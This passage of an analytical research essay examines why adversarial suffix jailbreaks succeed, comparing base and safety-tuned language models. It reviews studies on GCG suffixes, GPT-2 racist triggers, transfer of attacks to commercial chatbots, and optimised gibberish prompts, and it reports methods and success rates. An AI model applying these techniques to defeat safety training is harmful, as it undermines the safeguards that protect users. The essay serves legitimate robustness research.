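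The readings also predict different results for harmless targets. Suppose the attacker wants a tuned model to produce an odd but innocent sentence of 16 tokens, and the base model would give each token a probability of about 0.1. The whole sentence has a probability of about $10^{-16}$. Refusal training isn't meant to penalise such a sentence, so removing the refusals leaves its probability unchanged. If a suffix still makes the sentence likely, something other than a failed refusal must be the cause.

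Testing random suffixes should separate the predictor's share from that of refusal training. If refusals fail merely because the input is unfamiliar, random gibberish should often break them too, but it should rarely do so if the optimised suffix works by steering the predictor.

None of these tests is quite as clean as the table suggests. A suffix that contains a garbled instruction might affect the base model the same way it would affect a human reader. A suffix that has no effect on the base model has not necessarily switched off a refusal, because tuning also teaches a model to follow instructions, and the suffix could exploit that skill instead. Instruction tuning is also why $F(x)$ can exceed one. Base models often ramble where a chatbot would answer, so a tuned model whose refusals have failed may comply more readily than its base model.

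### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula describes the best solution for prompts in the tuning data. If no tuning prompt contained a particular string of gibberish, the training objective doesn't constrain what the model does after that string, so any refusal there depends on how the network generalises.

Even on familiar requests, tuned models fall well short of the ideal. Suppose a base model that has just written a compliant opening would back out once in a thousand times. With the same invented refusal factor as before, and a reward model that scores a late refusal as highly as an early one, the ideal tuned model's odds of carrying on are about $999 \times 2.3 \times 10^{-6}$, or 0.0023, so it should back out more than 99% of the time. But the tuned models that Qi and colleagues tested carried on more than half the time when given the first few tokens of a harmful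 answer.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the concentration of training's effect in the first few tokens to the way training works token by token. Early tokens affect everything that follows, so they receive a stronger training signal whichever tuning method developers use. Lyu and colleagues' explanation, that a base model can already finish a refusal, leads to much the same conclusion. A different design can change this. *ShallowDefend* trains a model to assess the conversation before it decides, which spreads the effect of the training over the assessment.

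Llama 2-Chat shows how messy the real process is. Touvron and colleagues first trained the smaller chat models on answers that the largest one had written and a reward model had selected. They then applied reinforcement learning with a penalty, whose weight was 0.01 for the 7-billion-parameter model. At that weight, a reward gap of 0.13 would produce the refusal factor in the example, and a gap of 1 would produce a factor of about $10^{-43}$. This second stage ran for only 200 to 400 iterations, so it probably didn't push the model to such extremes.

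As the reward, the team used a safety score for prompts they had tagged as risky and for answers whose safety score fell below a threshold, and a helpfulness score for everything else. On Meta's safety test set, the threshold caught only 55% of unsafe answers. If it missed an unsafe answer to an untagged prompt, that answer could earn a reward for being helpful.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two ways tuning can go wrong, either of which could cause a failed refusal. Developers may have specified the wrong target, so that complying after a strange suffix earns more reward than refusing. Or the target may be right, but the network has failed to reach it. The refusal factor would look the same in both cases, although the first needs a better reward model and the second needs better training.

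Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) offer some indirect evidence that the second problem is real in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They predicted which of two answers a preference dataset ranked higher, using the ratio between a tuned model's probabilities and those of its starting model. The refusal factor is built from the same ratio. Across six models, the ratio relied more on the exact words of an answer than a separate scoring layer trained on the same data, and it generally did worse than that layer once the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers. The evidence is indirect because they changed the answers, whereas a suffix changes the prompt.

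The starting model in the formula is often one that has already been tuned, rather than the raw base model. Rafailov and colleagues normally use a model trained on example answers, which may include refusals. Some tuning also has no penalty term, including the training on shared conversations that produced Vicuna. Fan (2026) derives the same formula in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, but cautions that practical algorithms need not reach it.

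A researcher can always divide a tuned model's odds by its base model's odds and call the result $F(x)$, however the developers did the tuning. But not every tuning method guarantees that $F(x)$ reflects the reward. $F(x)$ measures everything that tuning changed, and refusal is only one part of that.

### The argument that jailbreaks are unavoidable

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, argue that jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) persist because pretraining teaches a model to reproduce harmful text and tuning never removes that ability. They split a prompt into a concept, such as how to build a bomb, and a query, which is the wording around it. The attacker may change the query, including any suffix, but not the concept.

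Their first theorem is meant to show that a well-trained base model will imitate harmful text. If harmful prompts make up a share $\alpha$ of the data, the model's average error on them is at most

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\left(\text{training error} + \varrho\right)$$

where $\varrho$ allows for the gap between training data and new data. This is the same arithmetic as the bound on rare contexts in the imitation guarantee, and it has the same weakness. The error here can never exceed one, so a bound above one is empty. Su and colleagues estimate $\varrho$ from the number of parameters and the number of distinct prompts. For a billion parameters and ten billion prompts, their method gives about 0.22. They also cite an estimate that 0.2% of Llama 2's training documents were harmful, though they consider it far too low. With that figure, the bound is above 100. Even with no training error at all,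 more than a fifth of the prompts would have to be harmful before the theorem said anything about them.

The conclusion is still very likely true, because the measurements support it directly. The base Llama 2 model produced harmful content for most of Qi and colleagues' instructions. Meta had also chosen not to filter its pretraining data further for harmful content, partly so that the chat model would need fewer safety-tuning examples.

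The second theorem concerns tuned models. Picture a model's behaviour on one request as a point, with the probability of each possible answer as a coordinate. The point lies in the harmful zone if harmful answers have a total probability above some small threshold. There are many ways to write a harmful answer, so this zone takes up nearly all of the space. Su and colleagues assume that an attacker can move the point a distance of up to $\epsilon$, and they prove that a jailbreak exists with probability at least

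$$1 - \gamma_s\,\bigl(1 - \Phi(a_\epsilon)\bigr)$$

The term in brackets is roughly the fraction of the space the attacker cannot reach, and $\gamma_s$ measures how densely tuning can pack models into that region, compared with scattering them evenly. If tuning puts every model there, $\gamma_s$ is so large that the bound falls to zero or below. The theorem therefore shows that safety requires training to put models in a very small region, but not that training will fail to do so.

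The assumption about the attacker is a bigger problem for suffix attacks. Su and colleagues assume that a string of gibberish can change a model's answers, but the dispute is about why it can. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) tries more directly to explain this. It studies small changes to a harmful input that turn a refusal into an answer while the model still interprets the request as harmful. Such changes fit the view that suffix attacks exploit refusal training, though the theory treats inputs as continuous, whereas an attacker has to choose whole tokens.

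Su and colleagues also assume that tuning leaves every harmful answer possible, and they attribute this to the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The reweighting formula supports them, since $\exp(r/b)$ is never zero. But an answer with a probability of $10^{-43}$ still counts as possible, and language models give at least a tiny probability to almost any string, with or without a penalty.

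*Mission Impossible* favours the refusal reading, but largely because of how it sets up the problem. In its framework, the concept alone determines which answers are reasonable, and the query only makes some of them more or less likely. One of its examples is a question about James Bond followed by a few junk characters, which Su and colleagues say people can still understand. They then assume that a language model will also respond sensibly to such prompts. This assumption rules out the predictor reading from the start, and the framework does not easily account for a suffix that makes a model recite an unrelated sentence.

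Their experiment does not settle the question either. They changed the penalty so that, on harmful prompts, it kept the tuned model close to how the starting model behaves when reminded to be ethical. In the formula, this lowers the base odds that tuning starts from. The success rate of the 2023 suffix attack fell from 53% to 47.5% on one benchmark and from 47% to 38% on another. The refusal reading predicts such a fall, but so does the predictor reading, because a stronger tendency to refuse is harder for a suffix to overcome.

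## Attacks on models that were never trained to refuse

Under the refusal reading, a suffix search should achieve little on a model that was never trained to refuse. But researchers were already running such searches successfully on pure text predictors four years before the 2023 attack. The experiments vary a lot in what they made the models write and in how much that text differs from what a person might write.

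### A nonsense trigger for GPT-2

GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019, was trained only to predict web text, so it was never trained to refuse. It had probably read very few refusals either, because it predates chatbots that were trained to give them. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a string that would make the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, write racist text whatever the user typed next. They wrote thirty short racist statements by hand and searched for six tokens that made those statements likely. The idea is the same as in a suffix attack, except that the tokens go before the user's text instead of after it.

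The search produced a nonsense string with one meaningful word, the name of a racial group. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-2 the string with no other text, generated 100 continuations and labelled each by hand. They also tried the meaningful word alone, and tried the unchanged string on a larger GPT-2 that was not used in the search.

| Input | Model | Explicitly racist continuations |
|---|---|---|
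| Full trigger | GPT-2, 117 million parameters | 63% |
| The one meaningful word | GPT-2, 117 million parameters | 2% |
| Full trigger | GPT-2, 345 million parameters | 58% |

With 100 samples each, the gap between 63% and 2% is far too large to be luck. The trigger also kept working when the researchers replaced the racial group with another. The 2% comes from the smaller model, so it is only a rough natural baseline for the larger one. Each sample was supposed to get one of four labels, but the smaller model's four percentages add up to 110. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that judging what counts as racist is highly subjective.

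The researchers aimed for a type of content rather than an exact sentence. A strong language model continues the user's text grammatically, so they thought it impossible to get one particular sentence regardless of what the user had typed. This makes their result weaker than the exact-string attacks of 2023, although the continuations lasted several sentences, much longer than the statements used in the search.

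### What the trigger resembles

Wallace and colleagues also attacked models trained for narrower tasks, where they could often tell why a trigger worked. One task was to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Adding "nobody" to sentences that did follow made one model label 99.43% of them contradictions. In the training data, "nobody" was the word most strongly associated with contradiction, and the model relied on that association far too much.

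The GPT-2 trigger has no such obvious explanation. Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) looked for one in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* They found that the trigger also worked on OPT-350M, a base model from Meta. Its effect depended on the nonsense words, the last word, which names a racial group, and the order of the words. Deleting tokens from the left made racist output less frequent, and the last word alone did not produce it. Of the 24 possible orders of the trigger's four words, only six gave coherent racist text, and five of those six ended with the racial group. When the researchers replaced the racial group with each of 100 random English words, only five of the results were problematic.

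Subhash and colleagues then compared the trigger with ordinary sentences inside GPT-2. At its last layer, the smallest GPT-2 represents each token as a list of 768 numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over each sentence, compressed the averages to between 3 and 250 numbers, and measured the distances between groups of sentences. The trigger lay closest to the racist statements used in the search and to other racist text that the search had not used. It was further from sentences about climate change and from positive sentences about racial groups. Its distance from the positive sentences suggests that the trigger is not close to racist text merely because it names a group.

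They propose that the trigger acts as a rough substitute for hateful text, so the model continues as if its prompt contained some. Triggers for two other topics, vaccines and the flat Earth, fit this idea only partly. These triggers lay close to sentences on both sides of each argument, and the model's output also included both sides, so they seem to have set the topic more than the opinion.

The distances are weaker evidence than they appear. Subhash and colleagues warn that compressing the numbers may give an incomplete picture. The comparison is also somewhat circular. A model's last layer is used to predict the next token, so a string that makes racist text likely should look somewhat like racist text at that layer, no matter why it works.

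### Why a perfect predictor might respond to odd prompts

A strange-looking prompt can be effective even when the predictor is working correctly. In *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) studied predictors of coin flips, for which they could calculate the ideal prediction exactly and test every possible prompt. In one case, each training sequence came from one of two coins, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 70%. They looked for the prompt that best makes the predictor behave as if the flips came from the 70% coin.

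A typical run of that coin has seven heads and three tails, but the best prompt is all heads. Each head is 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 times as likely under the 70% coin, while each tail is only 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 times as likely. If the two coins start out equally probable, the odds in favour of the 70% coin are

$$3.5^7 \times 0.375^3 \approx 339 \qquad \text{after seven heads and three tails}$$

$$3.5^{10} \approx 276{,}000 \qquad \text{after ten heads}$$

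The 70% coin lands heads ten times in a row only about 3% of the time, but such a run is still much better evidence for that coin, because the other coin almost never produces one. Wenliang and colleagues found a similar result in a gambling task, where recordings of an expert player prompted expert play less well than the best prompt they found by exhaustive search.

The GPT-2 trigger contains stray capital letters, words run together and the name of a racial group. Text like that may be more common in abusive posts than anywhere else on the web. If so, an ideal predictor would also expect abuse to follow, and the trigger would not be evidence of a flaw. Testing this would require checking what follows similar strings in human writing, which neither Wallace and colleagues nor Subhash and colleagues did.

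However, the coin example does not apply to every gibberish prompt. The training data contained many runs of heads, so the ideal prediction after ten heads is well defined, and a trained model has had a chance to learn it. Training barely constrains the model's prediction after a string of tokens that appears nowhere in the data.

### How much a few tokens can control

Wallace and colleagues tested one kind of output. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, asked more generally which outputs a short prompt can produce. They borrowed the idea of a reachable set from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines such as aircraft. Given a passage of text $x_0$, the experimenter may put up to $k$ tokens of their choice, $u$, in front of it. In the experiments, the reachable set contains every token that some choice of $u$ makes the model's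 top prediction:

$$\mathcal{R}^k(x_0) = \{\, y : y = \arg\max_v P(v \mid u + x_0) \ \text{for some } u \text{ with } |u| \le k \,\}$$

The models were Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. The paper does not discuss tuning, but these are the names of the original base releases, and the paper describes its subject as models pretrained on next-token prediction. The passages came from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the prompts had at most ten tokens.

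| Target token | Share reached |
|---|---|
| The token that really came next, in 5,000 passages | at least 97% in all three models |
| Each of the 75 tokens the model thought likeliest, in 25 passages | at least 85% in all three models |
| Tokens drawn evenly from the likeliest to the least likely | 46% in Falcon-7b |

The first row is the least surprising, because a good language model often already ranks the true next token first or close to first, so many of these targets were easy to reach. In the last row, the search failed for over half of the targets, but when it succeeded, the number of added tokens needed was almost unrelated to how unlikely the target had been. Some of the least likely tokens in the vocabulary became the top prediction after four or fewer added tokens. All three figures are minimums, since a better search might have reached more targets.

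These results are weaker evidence about human-likeness than the percentages suggest. A token can be the top prediction with a probability of only a few per cent if the remaining probability is spread thinly over thousands of other tokens. The prompts also didn't have to be gibberish. A readable prompt that mentioned the target word might also have made it the top prediction, and a person would find that natural.

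Bhargava and colleagues also prove a limit on this kind of control for a single attention layer, the part of a language model that passes information between tokens. The layer's output for the passage alone may have a component at right angles to the desired output. If that component is longer than $k\gamma$, where $\gamma$ depends on the passage, the layer's weights and the size of the added vectors, no $k$ added tokens can cancel it. The limit loosens as more tokens are added. The theorem does not cover a whole model, which has many layers.

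Bhargava and colleagues forced only one token in their experiments and left longer outputs to future work. A simple count shows how different it is to force a longer output. They give Falcon's vocabulary as 65,536 tokens, or $2^{16}$, so there are about $2^{160}$ prompts of up to ten tokens. If the model always writes its top prediction, each prompt leads to exactly one output. There are $2^{320}$ possible strings of twenty tokens, so these prompts can reach at most about one in $10^{48}$ of them.

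An attacker can therefore use the prompt to control the model's next word quite freely, but cannot make the model produce an arbitrary long text. When a short prompt does produce a long text, most of the detail must come from what the model has already learned.

### Making a base model recite

Famous quotations are a good test of this, because a model may have seen them thousands of times. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, used optimised prompts to measure what a model has memorised. (Kolter, one of the inventors of the 2023 attack, was among them.) For a given text $y$, they searched for the shortest prompt $x^*$ that makes the model write $y$ exactly, and calculated

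$$\text{compression ratio} = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|}$$

where both lengths are in tokens. A ratio above one means the prompt is shorter than the text it produces, and they count such a text as memorised.

Their main tests used Pythia, a family of base models whose training data is public. They tried four kinds of text on the version with 1.4 billion parameters:

| Text | Did a shorter prompt produce it? |
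|---|---|
| Famous quotations | Yes, for almost half |
| Sentences from Wikipedia articles in the training data | Yes, for some |
| News sentences published after training | Never |
| Random tokens | Never |

Larger Pythia models had memorised more of the quotations. The results for random tokens held across several model sizes. A different search method gave the same overall pattern, so the pattern does not seem to depend on the method. The search may still miss some short prompts, which would make the true compression ratios higher than those measured.

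A few optimised tokens can make a language model trained only to predict text write a specific quotation word for word. The attack has no refusal to overcome, and a person who read those tokens would not normally respond with that quotation. However, the quotation itself was written by people and appears many times in the model's training data.

Schwarzschild and colleagues add that optimised prompts can make a model write anything, including text it never saw in training, if the prompt can be at least as long as the text. If that is right, a base model can be made to write a random string that no person would. But a prompt that long could contain the whole string, and it isn't strange for a model to copy its input. Schwarzschild and colleagues reject an older definition of memorisation because it would count any text that a model repeats on request.

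Even short prompts may contain clues to the output. In one example from a separate test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a tuned model, two added tokens were enough to produce a particular quotation, and one of them was the start of the quotation's first word. A person who knew the quotation and had already been asked for a famous quote could have used that clue too.

### Gibberish in place of an ordinary prompt

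The most direct comparison of base and tuned models comes from Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*. For each ordinary prompt, they sampled some of the model's continuations, then searched for a gibberish string of tokens that made those continuations about as likely as the original prompt did. They kept the gibberish if the remaining difference, measured as a KL divergence, was at most 10 nats.

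That limit is stricter than it sounds, because the divergence adds up over the whole continuation. In an earlier paper, *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) ran the same kind of search on Vicuna, a tuned model, and asked GPT-4 to guess each prompt from the text that prompt had produced. In the five examples in the main text, GPT-4's readable guesses were 13 to 19 nats from the original prompt, and the gibberish was 2 to 4 nats away. Much of the gibberish keeps key words from the original, so a person could often guess what it was about. A request about aerating soil, for example, became a jumble that still contained "aerate soil".

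The 2025 study covered nine base models and eight tuned ones, all with 3 billion parameters or fewer. Eight of the base models had a tuned partner. The search started from 1,200 prompts for each model, so the number of successful replacements gives a rough success rate:

| Model | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 96% | 89% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 74% | 64% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 53% | 52% |
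| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 56% | 90% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 44% | 90% |
| SmolLM2, 135M | 95% | 90% |
| SmolLM2, 360M | 89% | 93% |
| SmolLM2, 1.7B | 74% | 57% |

The average is 73% for the base versions and 78% for the tuned ones, but the search did better on the base version in five of the eight pairs. Most of the tuned models' lead comes from the two Qwen models. These results give no sign that a model needs chat or refusal training before gibberish can steer it.

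Some recent base models were trained on chat-like text. To avoid this problem, Melamed, McCabe and Huang trained a small model from scratch only on simple children's stories. The search found replacements for 2,043 of 5,000 prompts, or 41%. The model's vocabulary consisted of whole words, which makes the replacements easier to read. One replacement for a sentence about a boy called Tom playing in the grass was a list of animals, names and other unrelated words that included "Tom" and ended with a full stop. Removing the full stop changed the model's output far more than removing any other token, and the same was true of the original sentence. The output therefore depends partly on a sentence having just ended.

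However, for the two models whose training data the researchers could examine, the gibberish used rarer tokens than the natural prompts did. The researchers suggest that a model may have had too little training on rare tokens, which would give the search more to exploit. The model also processes the gibberish differently from natural prompts, even though the two produce similar text. A simple classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy from the model's internal activations.

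The search targeted the model's own response to a normal prompt, so the output was bound to fall within the human range if that response did. The experiment shows that gibberish can mostly select an ordinary response, but it doesn't test whether gibberish can produce an unusual one.

### Readable but irrelevant prompts

Readable prompts can also have unexpected effects. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) used one language model to write instructions unrelated to a task, such as a persona or a ritual to adopt, and kept those that most changed another model's answers. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, one kind of irrelevant prompt made OLMo-3-7B choose option A 74% of the time, compared with 24% when the prompt directly told it to always pick the first answer.

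This is weaker evidence about models trained only to predict text, because the OLMo model was instruction-tuned. Tuned models learn to follow instructions, including instructions to adopt an irrelevant persona. The paper also tested a Llama 3.2 model and two Qwen 3.5 models, but it was not designed to compare base models with tuned ones.

In a more relevant test, Batorski and colleagues replaced the readable prompts with mostly meaningless characters, leaving just enough English to specify the format of the answer. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the gibberish raised accuracy about as much as readable prompts did. It was usually much worse at forcing option A. With the largest model, readable prompts produced option A almost every time, and gibberish did so 57% of the time.

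Batorski and colleagues also report that gibberish could steer models toward wrong answers. With gibberish, the three smaller models were wrong 76% to 83% of the time, but that is not much worse than random guessing, which is wrong 75% of the time on GPQA's four-option questions.

Their conclusion that forcing a very specific output requires a coherent prompt is too strong, given what optimised gibberish did to Pythia. They asked a language model to invent a few dozen candidates per round and never adjusted individual tokens to fit the target. A fairer conclusion is that gibberish rarely has a precise effect unless someone has optimised it closely for that effect.

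### If the model breaks no rule

Nobody trained GPT-2 to avoid racist text, so making it produce some does not overcome any safeguard. The web contains a great deal of racism, and a model that predicts web text accurately has to be able to reproduce it. On this view, the experiments on base models have little to do with jailbreaks, which make a model do something its developers tried to prevent.

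That is a fair point about security, but an argument that relies on imitation also depends on people's behaviour being a good guide to the model's. GPT-2 produced explicit racism in about one in fifty samples when given only the trigger's one meaningful word, and in more than half when given the whole trigger. If a few meaningless tokens can cause a change of that size, watching a model on ordinary text is a poor way to learn what it might do on other text. This is a problem whether or not the developers had a rule against the result.

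It also counts against the strictest form of the refusal reading, in which gibberish can affect a model only by switching off its refusals. GPT-2, Pythia and the children's-story model had no refusals to switch off. But when an attacker uses a suffix on a chatbot, it may still work mainly by disabling refusals, even if it could steer the underlying predictor, because disabling refusals may be the easier way to lower the loss.

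The outputs themselves fit the imitation argument better. The long ones were racist rants, famous quotations and normal responses to normal prompts, all of which people write. The least human outputs were single tokens that the model had been very unlikely to produce before the search, and one odd token is very different from a sustained answer that no person could have written.

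## The same attack on base and tuned models

To estimate how much of a suffix's effect on a chatbot comes from fragile refusals, researchers can run the same attack on a model before and after tuning and compare the success rates. Several groups have published roughly this comparison. The researchers who ran the earliest one warned against concluding that tuning protects a model very well, even though their results seemed to show this.

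### Toxic words from three models

A month before the suffix attack on chatbots appeared, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tried to elicit toxic words from GPT-2, the first LLaMA model and Vicuna, a chatbot built on LLaMA. They took harmless conversations between a person and an assistant from a public dataset and let the attacker add up to 30 tokens to the user's message. An attempt succeeded if the target, one to three tokens of toxic text, appeared anywhere in the reply. As in a real chatbot, the marker that opens the assistant's turn always came after the attacker's tokens.

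The team used two existing search methods, called ARCA and GBDA, and placed the added tokens either after the user's question or before it.

| Model | ARCA, after the question | ARCA, before the question | GBDA, after | GBDA, before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 84% | 67% | 16% | 12% |
| LLaMA | 61% | 2% | 10% | 1% |
| Vicuna | 8% | 6% | 1% | 0% |

The first column of results is further evidence against the strictest refusal reading, since neither GPT-2 nor LLaMA had refusals to remove. It also suggests that tuning helps a model resist the attack, because the success rate fell from 61% on LLaMA to 8% on Vicuna. The odds formula would predict this drop if tuning multiplies the base odds of a toxic word by a factor well below 1, since the search then has to raise the base odds much further.

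The second column doesn't fit this pattern. When the tokens came before the question, ARCA succeeded on 2% of attempts against LLaMA and 6% against Vicuna, so Vicuna, the tuned model, was if anything slightly easier to attack. Tuning can't explain the low success rate against LLaMA, which was untuned. More likely, the search could not control LLaMA's output with tokens that far from it.

The three models also make an imperfect comparison. GPT-2 is older and much smaller than the other two, so its 84% is weak evidence about tuning. The paper's text describes LLaMA as trained to chat, but its table lists LLaMA as having no alignment training, and Meta's original LLaMA models were trained only to predict text. The table also has no row for conversations without an attack, although a particular toxic word would rarely appear in a reply to a harmless conversation.

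### Why a failed attack proves little

The attacks on Vicuna might have failed because the model was robust or because the searches were weak. Carlini and colleagues tested the second possibility by running the searches on problems known to have solutions. They took snippets of Wikipedia text, put up to a million different short strings in front of each, and recorded what GPT-2 wrote next. For example, GPT-2 nearly always writes "Obama" after "Barack", but putting "The first name [" in front of "Barack" makes a closing bracket likely. This brute-force method found outputs that occurred only about once in a million tries. They then used ARCA and GBDA to search for any string that produced the same output.

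ARCA solved 11% of these problems and GBDA 3%. With ten times as many tokens, they solved only 31% and 10%. Because both searches miss most of the known solutions on GPT-2, they can't be used to show that Vicuna has none.

Image attacks gave a second reason for doubt. Mini GPT-4 is a system that converts a picture into inputs for Vicuna while leaving Vicuna's weights unchanged. Pixels can change by tiny amounts, which makes the search for an attack far easier than swapping whole tokens. By altering the picture, Carlini and colleagues made Mini GPT-4 produce the chosen toxic text every time, even though Vicuna had resisted over 90% of the text attacks. This doesn't prove that an equally effective text attack exists, because a picture can supply inputs that no sequence of tokens can. The team only conjectured that a better text search might also make a tuned model produce harmful output.

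Zou and colleagues confirmed this a month later. They tested whether attacks could make Vicuna output an exact string, using targets much longer than one to three tokens. GBDA never succeeded, while their own search usually did.

The paper also tested an older search, AutoPrompt, and the results show how much a weak search can exaggerate the benefit of tuning. On requests not used in the search, AutoPrompt's suffix succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 35% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. With the new search, the gap between the same two models shrank from 63 points to 14.

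*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) describes the same difficulty in a simple setting, where the only forbidden outputs are those containing the word "purple". Suffixes became harder to find as the researchers trained models to avoid the word and then trained them against attacks. The search needed longer suffixes, more steps and sometimes a hand-written starting point. Tuned models will therefore tend to look safer than they are if every model gets the same amount of search.

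### Malicious examples instead of suffixes

*How Trustworthy are Open-Source LLMs?* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the clearest early comparison of base and chat versions, used attacks handwritten in plain English instead of suffixes. Each prompt contained a scripted conversation in which one character asks for something objectionable and the other has an "internal thought" about being encouraged to misbehave, then complies. The model had to continue a second conversation of the same kind. The researchers tested eight kinds of failure, including toxic language, stereotypes, choosing a made-up answer and agreeing with a false sum, and averaged the eight success rates.

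Tuning raised the average for Falcon and Mistral and lowered it for MPT and Llama 2. Mo and colleagues explain this by what the tuning taught. The Falcon and Mistral versions concentrated on following instructions, which made them more willing to follow malicious ones. The training of MPT's and Llama 2's chat versions included examples or feedback meant to make them harmless. (The paper also blames the web text in Falcon's training, but Falcon's base version learned from web text too.)

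A change in success rate after "tuning" therefore means little unless we know what the tuning included. Most chatbots get both instruction training, which can raise the refusal factor, and refusal training, which lowers it.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about whether the predictor departs from human behaviour. A person asked to continue a script in which a character misbehaves might well write more misbehaviour, so a good predictor should do the same. Some of the tests don't require misbehaviour in the usual sense. In the privacy test, for example, the attack succeeds if the model repeats a phone number the prompt has just supplied.

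The effect of model size suggests that the scripted attack and the suffix attack exploit different things. Among Mo and colleagues' base models, larger versions were more vulnerable to the scripted attack in every family that came in several sizes, perhaps because they are better at picking up a pattern from an example. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models are harder to attack with suffixes. It attributes this to the search having more trouble finding a good suffix on a larger model, so the result may again reflect a weak search rather than a robust model.

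### Suffixes carried from one model to another

If the refusal reading is right, a suffix found on a chatbot should have little effect on a base model. Researchers can test this because a suffix found on one model sometimes works on another. Zou and colleagues found suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, another open chatbot built on LLaMA, then tried them on other models with 388 new requests.

On Pythia-12B, the suffixes succeeded almost every time, but so did asking the model to start its answer with "Sure, here's". On the other open models tested, the suffixes did much better than this instruction. This fits the view that the suffixes work by overcoming refusals, since a model that doesn't refuse needs no special string to comply.

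I give this result limited weight for three reasons. First, when a plain instruction already works nearly 100% of the time, a suffix can barely raise the success rate, even if it strongly affects the model. Second, according to a later replication, Zou and colleagues scored answers largely by looking for refusal phrases, so a base model's rambling would count as a success if it contained no apology. Third, they say they used each model's default conversation format. Pythia's base models don't have one, so the team may have tested a version tuned for chat.

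The commercial chatbots had refusals, and there the suffixes made a real difference:

| Model | Request alone | Request plus "Sure, here's" | Best single suffix | Any of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 5.7% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 13.1% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

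The last column counts a request as broken if at least one suffix worked, which makes the attack look stronger than a typical single suffix would be. For PaLM 2, the team also checked eight answers to each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied.

Zou and colleagues suggest that the attack may have worked more often on GPT-3.5 (86.6%) than on Claude 2 (2.1%) because Vicuna, which was used to find the suffixes, was trained on ChatGPT's answers. In image recognition, attacks transfer especially well between a model and a copy trained on its outputs, so the gap may not be due to safety training. One could test this by finding suffixes on a model trained on Claude's answers and checking whether they work better against Claude. Anthropic's chat interface also seemed to block some requests before they reached the model.

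If Vicuna copied its refusals from ChatGPT, the suffixes may transfer to GPT-3.5 because the two models refuse similarly. But transfer can happen without refusals. Zou and colleagues cite earlier work in which roughly half of a set of three-token prompts found on GPT-2 also drew toxic text from davinci-002, a later OpenAI model. GPT-2 had no refusals, so those prompts must have relied on something else the models had in common.

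Joining three suffixes into one long string raised the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 to 79.6% but lowered it on GPT-4 to 24.2%. GPT-4 more often failed to interpret the longer input and responded with a request for clarification, much as a person might.

### Different tunings of the same base model

Later work found transfer much less reliable. In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) tested 13 open chat models. Six, from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, had safety training based on preferences between answers. The other seven had mostly learned by imitating example answers. They measured a suffix's effect by how much it raised the share of requests that a model answered harmfully.

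Suffixes found on Vicuna and Guanaco had almost no effect on any of the six preference-trained models. They worked better on some of the other models, such as MPT-7B-Chat and Koala-7B. Even suffixes found on Llama-2-7B-Chat did not work reliably on the 13-billion-parameter version of the same model.

Meade and colleagues reproduced much of the 2023 work. Using the original requests and scoring method, they got similar success rates on four open models that both teams had tested. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5. That result is an exception to the pattern they found, because OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 with human preferences.

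Their most useful experiment for separating the effects of pretraining and tuning used several models built on the same base, Llama-2-7B. One was Meta's chat version. The researchers tuned three more: one on answers copied from Meta's chat model, one on ordinary instructions plus a few hundred safety examples, and one on examples that a base model had generated from written guidelines. On plain harmful requests, these three were almost as safe as Meta's version. Under direct attack, the rate of harmful answers from the models trained by imitation rose by at least 40 percentage points after only 100 search steps, while the rate for Meta's model did not rise at all.

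The base model was the same, so the difference must come from tuning. A model can copy another's refusals well enough to pass a safety test but still lack their resistance to suffixes. This is good evidence that resistance depends heavily on the details of refusal training.

But it does not show that suffixes work by switching off refusals. Suppose one tuned model would comply with a plain request once in a thousand times and another once in a billion. Both would look safe on a few hundred requests. If a suffix raised the base model's odds of complying by a large factor, and both tuned models inherited the same increase, it could break the first and barely affect the second. Ruling this out would require running the suffixes on the Llama-2-7B base model, but the study compares only tuned models.

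It is also unclear whether learning from preferences made the difference. Meade and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data in two ways, by imitation and on preferences, and found both versions equally easy to attack. They suspect that the model was too small or the data too limited to show a difference. Another possibility is that Llama 2-Chat and the other resistant models had more and better safety training, including extensive testing by people trying to break them.

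Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, found that attack prompts carry over best from a model to versions that other developers have fine-tuned from it. The source models were all chat models that already had safety training, although the paper calls them "pretrained". The fine-tuned versions could therefore have inherited the weakness from either pretraining or safety training.

### Safety training during pretraining

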